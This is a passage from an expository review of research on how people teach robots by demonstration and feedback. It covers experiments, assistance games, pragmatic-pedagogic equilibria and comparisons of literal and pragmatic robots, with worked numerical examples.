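Suppose people try such a jump three times as often when they have strong jumpers, and the observer starts with even odds. An observer who only counts landings assigns "strong" a probability of 3/4 after a clean jump and 1/4 after a failed one. An observer who also considers why the person jumped assigns it 9/10 after a clean jump and 1/2 after a failed one. A demonstrator with strong jumpers is therefore more convincing to the second observer whether or not she lands cleanly. If she expected the observer only to count landings, she could give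 the same evidence without risk by jumping where there was no red tile.

Ho and colleagues simulated demonstrators who planned for each kind of observer. Both kinds of demonstrator jumped more than a literal human, but only those who expected the observer to reason about their intentions took more *risky* jumps. The real Show group did the same, making 0.71 more jumps per round than the Do group, with about 2.7 times the odds that a jump was risky. This is the best evidence in these studies that demonstrators rely on an observer's ability to see what they are trying to do, rather than just displaying useful facts.

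The table shows the model fits alongside those from the tile experiment. The two experiments' weights are not directly comparable because points were worth different amounts in each.

| | Tiles, Do | Tiles, Show | Jumpers, Do | Jumpers, Show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 29 | 39 | 41 |
| Improvement in fit | 100.78 | 391.60 | 174.27 | 1,328.24 |
| Expected from noise, at three parameters each | 87 | 87 | 117 | 123 |
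| Average κ (standard error) | 2.55 (0.74) | 5.31 (1.35) | 1.49 (0.33) | 5.68 (0.78) |

This time, the model of planning over an observer's beliefs fitted even the Do group significantly better, though nobody had told that group about an observer. Perhaps some of them imagined one. More likely, the extra parameters again absorbed unrelated habits, such as trying out the jumpers for fun. The result also depends on the number of extra parameters. The paper's supplement gives four per person, not three, and its list of parameters confirms this. With four, the figure expected from noise is 156, and the improvement in the Do group is no longer significant (p is about .15).

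The groups differ by either count. In both experiments, Ho and colleagues randomly shuffled people's group labels 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a difference in average improvement as large as the actual one.

In the second half of the study, 320 new people watched the demonstrations and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Show demonstrations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, based on the reported coefficient of 0.90 (the text of the paper gives 2.31). Half of the observers had read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the answer. Reading this had no effect on their accuracy (p = .90) or confidence.

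Ho and colleagues suggest that interpretation could add little because the observers chose between only two possibilities and the demonstrations already differed greatly in clarity. Many of the other observers may also have worked out for themselves that their partner was trying to show them something. If they did, we can learn little from the comparison about the value of a pragmatic reading.

### Recognising that somebody is communicating

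People can make such guesses from movement alone. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that we take a movement as communicative when it quickly becomes clear that it is not meant to change anything in the physical world. For example, waving at a friend moves no object, and repeating the wave makes it even less likely that the person is swatting a fly.

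In Royka and colleagues' first study, people watched a moving dot representing a walker and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the walker was to be communicating with an observer overhead. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative people found it (r = .80, and .87 in a replication). Repeating a movement also raised the ratings. Adding borders that gave the walker a practical reason to take the same path lowered the average rating from 4.64 to 2.99, so people were responding to the lack of a practical explanation and not just to the path's odd shape.

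They then compared the ratings with the predictions of a computer model that works out how likely each path is to have any physical goal, and the two correlated at .77. People gave higher ratings than the model predicted to paths that doubled back on themselves, and lower ratings to paths that looked like an ordinary trip for a while before they stopped making sense. Royka and colleagues take this as a sign that it matters how quickly the purpose of a path becomes clear, much as it does in the legibility score for robot motion.

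Videos of hand movements gave similar results. In each pair, one clip showed an ordinary movement, such as wiping one's hands, and the other showed the same movement either done in an unusual place or done three times. When asked which was communicative, participants in the United States chose the displaced movement 84% of the time and the repeated one 91% of the time. Among the Tsimane', who live by farming and foraging in the Bolivian Amazon, the figures were about 56% and 63% (guessing would give 50%). Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood the question differently. Answers to an easier question support this caution. When asked whether someone else was in the room, the Tsimane' said yes for 79% of the movements that were both displaced and repeated, and the Americans for 95%.

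Royka and colleagues' participants would find the Show group's back-and-forth steps in the tile experiment communicative. But their studies treated practical and communicative goals as alternatives, which Royka and colleagues list as a limitation. Someone who teaches while doing a task has both goals, and most of her movements still make practical sense, so it may be hard to tell that she is teaching. Ho and colleagues tested this with the observer described earlier, which is uncertain whether a demonstrator means to inform anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, its belief that the demonstrator does was only 0.09 higher for the Show group than for the Do group with the tiles, and 0.17 higher with the jumpers. Both differences were statistically significant, but a robot relying on differences this small would often confuse people who are showing a task with people who are only doing it.

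In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank (2025) ran six online experiments with 231 American adults. Participants were more likely to draw pragmatic inferences when the communicator had acted intentionally. They drew these inferences from communicative actions without language as well as from speech, and they took into account what the communicator knew.

### Rewards and punishments as messages

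People can also teach by reacting to what a learner does. A programmer who lets people reward a robot might assume that those people are supplying the reward function for it to maximise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people use feedback this way or to communicate which actions are right.

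They had people train cartoon dogs to follow a path round a garden and into a house. After each move, the trainer set a slider anywhere from a mild electric shock, through doing nothing, to a few treats. Suppose the trainer gives a treat for each step towards the house. A dog that takes treats to mean "that was right" will soon reach the house, but a dog that wants as many treats as possible will walk up the path, go back, and walk up it again. A trainer who thinks of treats as incentives should prevent this by punishing backward steps enough, as potential shaping does, or by rewarding only arrival at the house.

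In the first experiment, the feedback of 36 out of 39 people contained at least one loop that would reward a treat-seeking dog for continuing to go round. Ho and colleagues checked this against each trainer's own opinion of which mixtures of scolding, praise, shocks and treats a dog would find worthwhile. One six-move loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned the dog an average of 1.20, on a scale where a serving of treats counted as 1.

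Ho and colleagues tested whether people treat praise as a message and biscuits as an incentive. They gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and another 40 a scale with only scolding and praise. Profitable loops were about equally common in the two groups, with 36 people creating them in the first and 35 in the second.

The trainers became less generous as a dog improved. When a single dog learnt the route and then followed it perfectly for two days, the six-move loop still earned it 0.67. After seven perfect days in another version, the loop earned 0.19, which is not significantly different from zero, although people were still rewarding correct steps along the way. The later feedback is therefore weaker evidence against the incentive view than the feedback on isolated moves, but other loops may still have earned the dog a positive total.

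This evidence suggests that a learner that takes human feedback at face value can end up walking in circles. Treating the feedback as a message solves only part of the problem, because the trainers did not all use the same code. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 trainers rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as Ho and colleagues had expected from people using feedback to communicate. Another 16 rewarded a dog for stepping onto any part of the path, even when it was going the wrong way. They seem to have been showing which places were allowed, and a learner that assumed the first code would interpret some of their rewards as approval for walking backwards.

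People also seem to interpret punishment as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, as long as they communicated something.

### Paid teachers on small grids

In the tile and jumper experiments, people knew exactly what the watcher might be unsure of. The tile demonstrators had practised with all eight reward functions before teaching any of them, and the jumper demonstrators knew that their partner had one question to answer. Someone teaching a robot to tidy a kitchen doesn't know what the robot is unsure of. She may demonstrate something the robot has already learned, or leave out the one thing it has wrong. A pragmatic robot would then draw strong conclusions from an omission that she didn't intend to convey anything.

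The instructions were also unusually clear. On each round, people in the tile experiment's Show group saw an on-screen instruction to show their partner which colours were safe, and they could earn money from the partner's success. The Do group heard nothing about a partner. The experiment did not include a third group, who knew that somebody was learning from them but had not been asked or paid to teach. Most people with a robot in the house would presumably be in that position much of the time. Their communicative weight might lie between the Do and Show averages or outside them, and it could change from one chore to the next.

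The participants were mostly online workers who had agreed to follow instructions for a small fee, and they may have put more effort into a short game than they would into a routine chore like loading the dishwasher. Their partners in the grid experiments were people, so participants didn't have to judge whether a machine would notice a detour or how much it would infer from one. The partners also watched only afterwards, so demonstrators never found out whether they had been clear. At home, a demonstrator could see the robot get something wrong and show it again.

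## The view that communication follows from a shared goal

In the κ model, the woman whose robot doesn't know whether it may drive over her rug values the robot's belief for its own sake. But she may have a plainer reason to walk across the rug. Suppose the robot takes the short way over the rug only when it is at least 80% sure that it may, each short trip saves her a point of waiting, and she has ten errands for it this week. Her detour across the rug loses her 2 points but raises the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, so it takes the short way on all ten errands and saves her 10 points. She would therefore make the detour even if she cared only about her own convenience.

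On this view, a model of the person doesn't need a separate weight on communication. The person benefits from what the robot does next, and the robot does better when it understands what the person wants, so an informative action already earns the person reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that sharing a reward function gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the function contains no term for either. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, applies the same view to robots that make their own goals clear to people. She and her colleagues had been adding the need for transparency to the robot's objective, but she thinks it should follow from solving the interaction problem well.

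The two views predict different behaviour. A woman with a large κ makes an extra effort for any increase in the robot's belief, whereas a woman who only wants the errands done makes it only for increases that change what the robot does. If the robot is already 85% sure about the rug, it will take the short way anyway, so the second woman walks straight to the door. She does the same if the robot is going back to the shop tonight. With a κ of 20, the first woman would make the detour in both cases.

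### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this precise by defining the assistance game, a Markov decision process with two players, a human H and a robot R. Each has a set of actions (A^H and A^R), and the next state depends on what both of them do. There is also a set Θ of possible goals, and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that depends on which goal θ in Θ is the true one. At the start, chance picks the first state and the goal from a distribution P₀ that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step both players receive the same reward, and together they try to maximise

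E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ]

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. The human's policy can depend on θ, and the robot's can depend only on what it has observed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies needs to track only the goal, the current state s, and the robot's belief b about θ. The pedagogic human in the κ model also plans over s and b. With a shared goal, however, the belief matters to the human only because it affects the robot's later actions.

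An optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learnt her goal. A person and a household robot make no such agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program both players, and they leave open how the two would arrive at matching policies on their own.

### Why an expert should not ignore the robot

A best response is the policy that earns the most reward given the other player's policy. A literal robot plays a best response to a human who works as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this human is not always playing a best response to the robot. Once the robot learns by treating her as an expert, she may do better by no longer acting as one.

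In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is a number from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. An expert human who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below a half, two paperclips if it is above a half, and one of each only if it is exactly a half.

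Say that θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If the robot sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees her make one of each, it concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each.

| She makes | Worth to her | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
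| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, choosing one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot can take this into account without changing its replies, because the average θ in that range is still a half. Neither player can then gain by switching strategy, so the pair is an equilibrium.

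She also doesn't try to show whether θ is 0.2 or 0.3, since the robot would make 90 staples either way. The κ model's belief term would give her a reason to do so.

### Simulated teachers on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how much teaching helps in a larger problem by having a simulated human steer a robot round a grid. In the first half of each game, the robot started in the middle of the map and learnt while the human steered. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward on each square came from either 3 or 10 landmarks, each with a weight between −1 and 1 that was given to the human but not the robot. The robot inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes a Boltzmann-like demonstrator.

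The expert version of the human collected as much reward as she could. In the example that the paper illustrates, she went straight to the best spot and stayed there, and the robot learnt where that spot was but little else. The teaching version visited both areas of high reward. Working out her exact best response would have taken too long, so the researchers had her pick the trajectory τ that maximised

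φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) is how much of each landmark's influence the trajectory accumulates, and φ_θ is the average amount the robot would expect from somebody with weights θ. So the person tries to collect reward while also moving the way the robot would expect from someone with her preferences.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 500 random sets of weights. The teacher did better on all three measures (F above 962 and p below .0001 for each), including regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. F values this large show that the advantage was very consistent, but they don't measure how much it increased the robot's reward.

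η sets the trade-off between reward and communication, and the researchers tuned it before the game by cross-validation. The shortcut therefore brings back something very like a communicative weight. In the exact game, how much she should sacrifice follows from the rewards and the robot's policy, but a modeller who can't compute that has to estimate a weight after all.

They also varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. The teacher did best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects perfect behaviour learns less, because many weights lead to the same best path and the teacher cannot show it which of them are right.

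### Planning for a robot that expects to be taught

The teacher on the grid plans for a literal robot, which treats her as an expert. A robot that knew she was teaching could learn more, and she could then plan for that robot, and so on without end. Dragan gives three reasons not to model people as solving such games in full: the computation is intractable, a game between players with different rewards can have many equilibria, and people don't make everyday decisions that way.

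Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, keep the game but replace the perfectly rational human with a noisy one. They let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) stand for the total reward that the team can expect from state s if the robot's belief is b, the two players take actions a_H and a_R, and the true goal is θ. The human sees the robot's action before choosing her own, and she follows the Boltzmann model:

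P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

This looks like the literal human's formula, but the Q-value now accounts for everything the robot will do after seeing her action. If chopping a tomato will make the robot fetch the right pan, the value of chopping already includes that benefit.

The robot knows this formula and uses it to update its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

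It then takes the action with the highest expected Q-value, averaged over the goals it considers possible and over what the human may do. Finally, the Q-values themselves have to satisfy

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[ Q(s′, b′, a′_H, a′_R; θ) ]

where the primes mark the next step. These definitions are circular. The new belief b′ depends on how likely the human was to take her action, that likelihood depends on the Q-values, and the Q-values depend on b′. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, a set of values and beliefs that agree with one another. They start at the last step, where there is no future to worry about, and work backwards, finding a fixed point at each step. At the fixed point she teaches in the way that the robot expects, and the robot interprets her in the way that she expects. Fisac and colleagues call this a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

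A game with a shared goal may have more than one equilibrium. For example, a person might press a red or a blue button to tell a robot whether to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the red object is one equilibrium, but pressing blue for the red object is another and works just as well if both players expect it. People usually settle on matching colours, though nothing in the equations favours that choice. If the robot computes one equilibrium while its owner uses the other, it will fetch the wrong object every time.

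Fisac and colleagues tried their solution in a simulated kitchen. Soup needs chopped, puréed tomatoes and sliced, toasted bread. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and the same bread. Either player can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In one scenario the human wants soup and the robot starts out expecting salad. The human waits on her second turn. The pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A literal robot doesn't make this inference, and the meal fails even though the human does the same things in both cases.

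With four recipes and a robot that began with no idea which one she wanted, the team made the right meal at these rates:

| Human's rationality | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large except when the human is very noisy. But both the human and the robot differ between the two columns, so we can't tell from the table whether the teams in the right column did better because the human taught or because the robot expected her to.

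### Solving larger games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn an assistance game into a problem with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what the robot sees. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule such as "make tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner can't see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. Researchers have many algorithms for POMDPs, but general games in which two players each have private information are much harder to solve.

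The difficulty is the number of possible rules. With |A^H| human actions and |Θ| goals, there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can pair each one with any of the robot's actions. In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player can make either ingredient or wait, so each has three actions. With six recipes, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to the robot's own three actions. Their algorithm plans backwards from the end, so at each step it already has the robot's reply to anything the human might do. Because the human knows her goal, the algorithm can compute her best action under each goal directly instead of searching through rules. They prove that the solution is still optimal. The method also works for a noisy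 human, as long as her choices depend only on her Q-values. For three recipes, the solution time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. For four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

The faster algorithm let Malik and colleagues separate the two players' contributions. They trained four robots, each with a different assumption about the human, and paired each with four simulated humans in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish.

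| Simulated human | Pragmatic robot, assumes perfect choice | Pragmatic robot, assumes noise | Literal robot, assumes perfect choice | Literal robot, assumes noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, perfect | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the gain came from the human's teaching. When she taught, a literal robot that assumed she was a perfect expert did as well as either pragmatic robot, and no robot did well when she didn't. This fits the results with human demonstrators, where a standard IRL algorithm also learnt more from people who were showing a task. The soup scenario shows that a pragmatic reading can matter, but in this kitchen it gave an advantage only over a literal robot that allowed for noise.

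Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people, most of them men with technical backgrounds, each worked with both kinds of robot on screen. People succeeded significantly more often with the pragmatic robot when there were five possible recipes, but there was no difference with two, three or four, and the overall advantage was marginal (p = .08). Ten of the 12 preferred the pragmatic robot. However, the researchers had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was only an "observer", and this may have affected their ratings. Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One had tried to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either robot.

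### AssistanceZero and the human it assumes

These kitchens and grids all have only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant watches the player and can also place or break blocks. Each correct action by either of them earns a point, and each wrong action loses one.

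A standard reinforcement learning method failed here because most of the assistant's early guesses about the house were wrong and lost it points, so it learnt to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts from the history of the game which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A tree search then uses these predictions to test sequences of actions and pick the most promising. With a simulated human, the resulting assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's block actions from 245 to 179. In a study with 16 people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

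This is good evidence that assistance games can be scaled up, but weaker evidence for the pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, because the simulated human doesn't plan to teach. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed her behaviour before training the assistant, using a method called piKL that starts from a network that imitates real players and adds a tree search to push its choices towards higher reward. Her policy depends on the state of the world and her goal, but not on what the assistant believes. They justify this by citing Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that an optimal human policy needs nothing else, though in the cited result the policies also depend on the robot's belief.

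In practice the network also uses earlier moves as input, and half of the 18 recorded games it was trained on show people building with a human helper, so it may reproduce some of the ways those people communicated. But it doesn't compute what the assistant will infer from a given block. With the human's policy fixed, the game becomes a POMDP for the assistant alone, and the assistant learns a best response to that policy, much as a literal robot does to an expert.

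Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans, and their results are a problem for anyone who relies on the Boltzmann model. A reward-maximising human with Boltzmann-like noise predicted real players' actions far worse than the imitation-based humans did, and was one of the two that produced the worst assistants. However, this simulated human had learnt to build alone, so the comparison did not test a pedagogic human.

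The assistant still learnt from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high. The player broke one block, and the assistant removed the others at that height. She wanted the block gone anyway, so showing the assistant that the walls were too high took no extra effort.

### The limit on what a literal robot can infer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study games in which all teaching is free in this way. Their first example shows what a literal robot misses. A human and a robot are building a four-block shape, and only the human knows whether she wants a wide shape or an L. She has placed the first block and the robot has put one on top of it, which suits both shapes. Each player has one block left to place, either at the side or on top, and she goes first. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the L needs one at the side and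 one on top, in either order. A correct block earns the team a point and a wrong one loses a point.

If she wants the wide shape, the payoffs are:

| | Robot: side | Robot: top |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: side** | 2 | 0 |
| **Human: top** | 0 | −2 |

If she wants the L, they are:

| | Robot: side | Robot: top |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: side** | 0 | 2 |
| **Human: top** | 2 | 0 |

Suppose she wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. A literal robot asks what a person working alone would have done. Somebody building the wide shape would certainly have chosen the side, and somebody building the L would have chosen it half the time. If the robot's belief in the wide shape was b beforehand, it is now

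b / (b + ½ · (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the calculation from the pavement example, where a belief of a half rose to two thirds. If b is 0.25 instead, the belief rises only to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, so the robot still thinks the L more likely, puts its block on top, and completes an L. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the L and would have completed it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, she gets the wrong shape whatever she does.

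Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the figure of 2b/(1 + b) already assumes a perfectly rational one. The ambiguity comes from the task, in which the side is a sensible place for a block under both goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a general version. Suppose that k actions are equally good for her true goal when she works alone, that m are equally good for the other goal, and that the k are all among the m. Then the robot's belief in the true goal after seeing one of the k can't exceed

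m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

which is always less than 1. They call a robot corrigible if the person can still steer it to her goal from any starting belief, and in the block game the literal robot is not.

### Solving the block game in one round

The pedagogic human in their model plans for a literal robot that sometimes slips. Its own choices follow the Boltzmann model with rationality parameter β_R. Take β_R = 1 and keep b at 0.25. After she puts a block at the side, the literal robot expects 0.8 points from the side and 1.2 from the top, so it chooses the side about 40% of the time. After she puts one on top, it follows with another on top only about 12% of the time. Her two options are then worth:

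| | Side | Top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| She wants the L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Working alone, she would have no preference between side and top for the L. With the literal robot, she prefers the top, because the robot is more likely to get the L right if she starts there. A perfectly rational pedagogic human therefore puts a block at the side only for the wide shape and on top only for the L. A pragmatic robot that knows this becomes certain of the wide shape when it sees a block at the side, and adds the second one. The team scores 2 points under either goal.

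This pair of policies could not have scored more even if the robot had known the person's goal from the start. No other pair can score higher, and neither player can gain by changing policy, so the pair is an optimal equilibrium. The players reach it after only one round of reasoning about each other.

The algorithm follows the same steps. For each goal, it finds the best actions for a human working alone, computes what a literal robot would believe after each action and how it would noisily reply, and then finds the human's best actions given those replies. If no two goals share an action and no signal reduces the reward, the robot can use the list of actions and goals as a codebook. Otherwise the algorithm reports that the method doesn't apply. Once the algorithm has the values for a robot that knows the goal, the remaining computation grows only with the number of goals times the number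 of actions for each player.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac see the code as a focal point, a solution that people tend to choose because it stands out, and suggest that the literal human's behavior determines which solution stands out. This explanation works in the block game, where a block on top would spoil the wide shape. It would not help with the red and blue buttons, because a person working alone has no reason to press either. A literal robot therefore learns nothing from a press, and the pedagogic human has no reason to prefer one button to the other.

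### Conditions on the one-round solution

The theorem applies only when signalling does not reduce the human's reward. It therefore does not cover the stationery example, in which the human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward to inform the robot, or the players in Ho and colleagues' second experiment who gave up more by taking risky jumps.

Each goal also needs its own action, so there can't be more goals than actions. The coloured-tile experiment had eight reward functions but only four directions to step in, and the Minecraft game has some 20,000 actions for its 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work a version in which each action narrows down the goals and several together identify one. They also rule out odd moves, such as putting a block far from the others, because somebody building alone would hardly ever make them. In the kitchen games, waiting was such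 a move, and it was sometimes the clearest signal available.

The pragmatic robot's certainty also depends on the human being close to perfectly rational. Let β_H be her rationality parameter. With b = 0.25 and β_R = 1, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape after a block at the side is 0.55 for β_H = 2, 0.86 for β_H = 5 and 0.99 for β_H = 10, all above the literal robot's 0.4. If she instead expects a more reliable literal robot, with β_R = 10, her choice makes little difference, because that robot would complete the L about 98% of the time after a block at the side and practically always after a block on top. With β_H = 10, the pragmatic robot's belief is then only 0.32, and it doesn't pass 0.5 until β_H reaches about 31.

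When b is below one third, β_H has to grow faster than exp(β_R · g) as β_R increases, where g is the difference between what the literal robot expects from the top and from the side after she puts a block at the side. Here g is 0.4. The surer the robot initially is of the wrong shape, the larger g is. If b is 0.01, a human who wants the L prefers the top by only 0.017 points even with β_R = 1. The pragmatic robot can read a block at the side as a clear sign of the wide shape only if people act reliably on a difference that small. So the robot is corrigible from any starting belief in the limit of perfect rationality, but not with an ordinary noisy human.

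People might still hit on the right code by intuition, without calculating it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have no data on whether they do, because their test had no human participants. They computed the two robots' beliefs in the block game for a range of starting beliefs and rationality parameters. A literal human who wants the L would put her block at the side half the time, and when she does, she would get the wrong shape from a pragmatic robot. This is the kind of error critics of pragmatic robots have in mind. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds to what she does, even if its model of her is wrong.

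## The view that behaviour should be read literally

A pragmatic robot, which assumes that people are teaching it, does well when they are. Fisac and colleagues hoped that robots could join in the way people naturally teach and interpret one another, and so become more perceptive collaborators. But a person near a robot may just be washing the dishes, without trying to teach it anything. Milli and Dragan compare the mistake of treating such a literal human as a teacher with the mistake of treating a teacher as a literal human. They conclude that the first is worse, so a robot that doesn't know which sort of person it is watching is safer if it reads her literally.

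Milli and Dragan also worry about the direction of the research. Robots began to learn reward functions from people because programmers couldn't write those functions down correctly. But a pragmatic robot needs a correct description of how people teach, which Milli and Dragan suspect is at least as hard to write down.

### A ranking of the four pairs

Milli and Dragan's proof covers any common-payoff game, where all players receive the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. The payoff can be the reward the two collect together, as in an assistance game. It can also be the accuracy of the robot's inference, as when a person gives a demonstration and the robot must then identify her reward function.

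Write BR(H) for the robot's best response to H. For every robot policy R,

U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R)

The proof assumes only that when the human adapts to a robot, her new policy does at least as well with that robot as her old one did. Milli and Dragan call this an improving response, and it doesn't require her to be a good teacher.

Now build the four players in order. H₀ is the literal human, and the literal robot R₀ is the best response to her. The pedagogic human H₁ makes an improving response to R₀. The pragmatic robot R₁ is the best response to H₁. The ranking is

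U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

and the proof takes one line for each inequality:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.

U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀.

U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a pragmatic robot with a pedagogic human does best, followed by a literal robot with a pedagogic human, then a literal robot with a literal human, and finally a pragmatic robot with a literal human. Adjacent pairs in this ranking can tie.

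The same argument works at deeper levels of reasoning. If the human plans for the pragmatic robot and the robot allows for that, the pair does at least as well as H₁ and R₁. Milli and Dragan accept that, in theory, deeper reasoning is always better when both players do it. They are concerned about a robot that reasons one level deeper than its user.

### The four pairs on the grass

In the strict version of the grass example, the pragmatic robot can assign probability 0 to the truth, which makes its error infinite on some measures. To keep the error finite, suppose that when grass is allowed, the pedagogic human takes the pavement 5% of the time and the literal human still takes it half the time. Both keep to the pavement when grass is forbidden.

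Each robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, and becomes certain that it is allowed if it sees someone cross the grass. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot's belief that grass is forbidden is 2/3, as before, and the pragmatic robot's is 1/(1 + 0.05), or 0.952.

We can score the robots by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a robot assigns to the truth. A robot that assigns the truth a probability of 1 has a log loss of 0, and one that assigns it a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69.

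Take the pragmatic robot with a literal human. If grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement and the robot loses 0.05. If grass is allowed, half the time she crosses it and the robot loses nothing. The other half of the time she takes the pavement, and the robot gives the truth a probability of only 0.048 and loses 3.04. Its average loss is

½ · 0.05 + ½ · (½ · 0 + ½ · 3.04) = 0.79

The same calculation for the other pairs gives this table, in which lower is better.

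| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Literal robot | 0.23 | 0.48 |

A robot that ignored the person and kept its even odds would lose 0.69, so the pragmatic robot does worse with a literal human than if it had never watched her. The literal robot learns something useful from both kinds of people.

### What the ranking supports

Milli and Dragan emphasise the comparison between a literal robot with a pedagogic human (a loss of 0.23 here) and a pragmatic robot with a literal human (0.79). But a designer chooses only the robot, and which robot does better depends on the user. The pragmatic robot does better with a pedagogic user, with a loss of 0.10 against 0.23, and the literal robot does better with a literal user, with 0.48 against 0.79.

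The ranking does guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case. Both robots do worst with a literal human, and the literal robot does at least as well with her as the other robot does. This is a good reason to choose the literal robot if a bad misreading would be very harmful, or if nobody has any idea how people will behave.

A designer who cares about average performance needs to know how many people teach. Let q be the share of people who are pedagogic. The pragmatic robot has the lower average loss when

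0.10q + 0.79(1 − q) < 0.23q + 0.48(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 0.70. The threshold depends on how strongly the robot expects people to teach. If the pedagogic human took the pavement 20% of the time when grass was allowed, the pragmatic robot would draw a milder conclusion from seeing her there, and it would come out ahead once about 59% of people were pedagogic.

In other tasks the threshold is much lower. In Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen, with noisy humans and robots that allowed for noise, the pragmatic robot succeeded 97% of the time when the human taught, compared with 75% for the literal robot. When she didn't teach, the pragmatic robot succeeded 41% of the time and the literal robot 48%. The four rates follow the order of the theorem. The pragmatic robot would have made more correct dishes overall if just a quarter of people taught.

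The comparison also depends on how the robots are scored. In their own experiments, Milli and Dragan count only whether the robot's single best guess is right. The two robots then tie on the grass, because both guess "forbidden" after seeing the pavement and the pragmatic robot is not penalised for being too sure. Suppose instead that grass is allowed 70% of the time and both robots are given this figure. The literal robot guesses "allowed" whatever it sees, so it is right 70% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right 96.5% of the time with pedagogic people and 65% with literal people, so it is right more often overall if more than about 16% of people are pedagogic.

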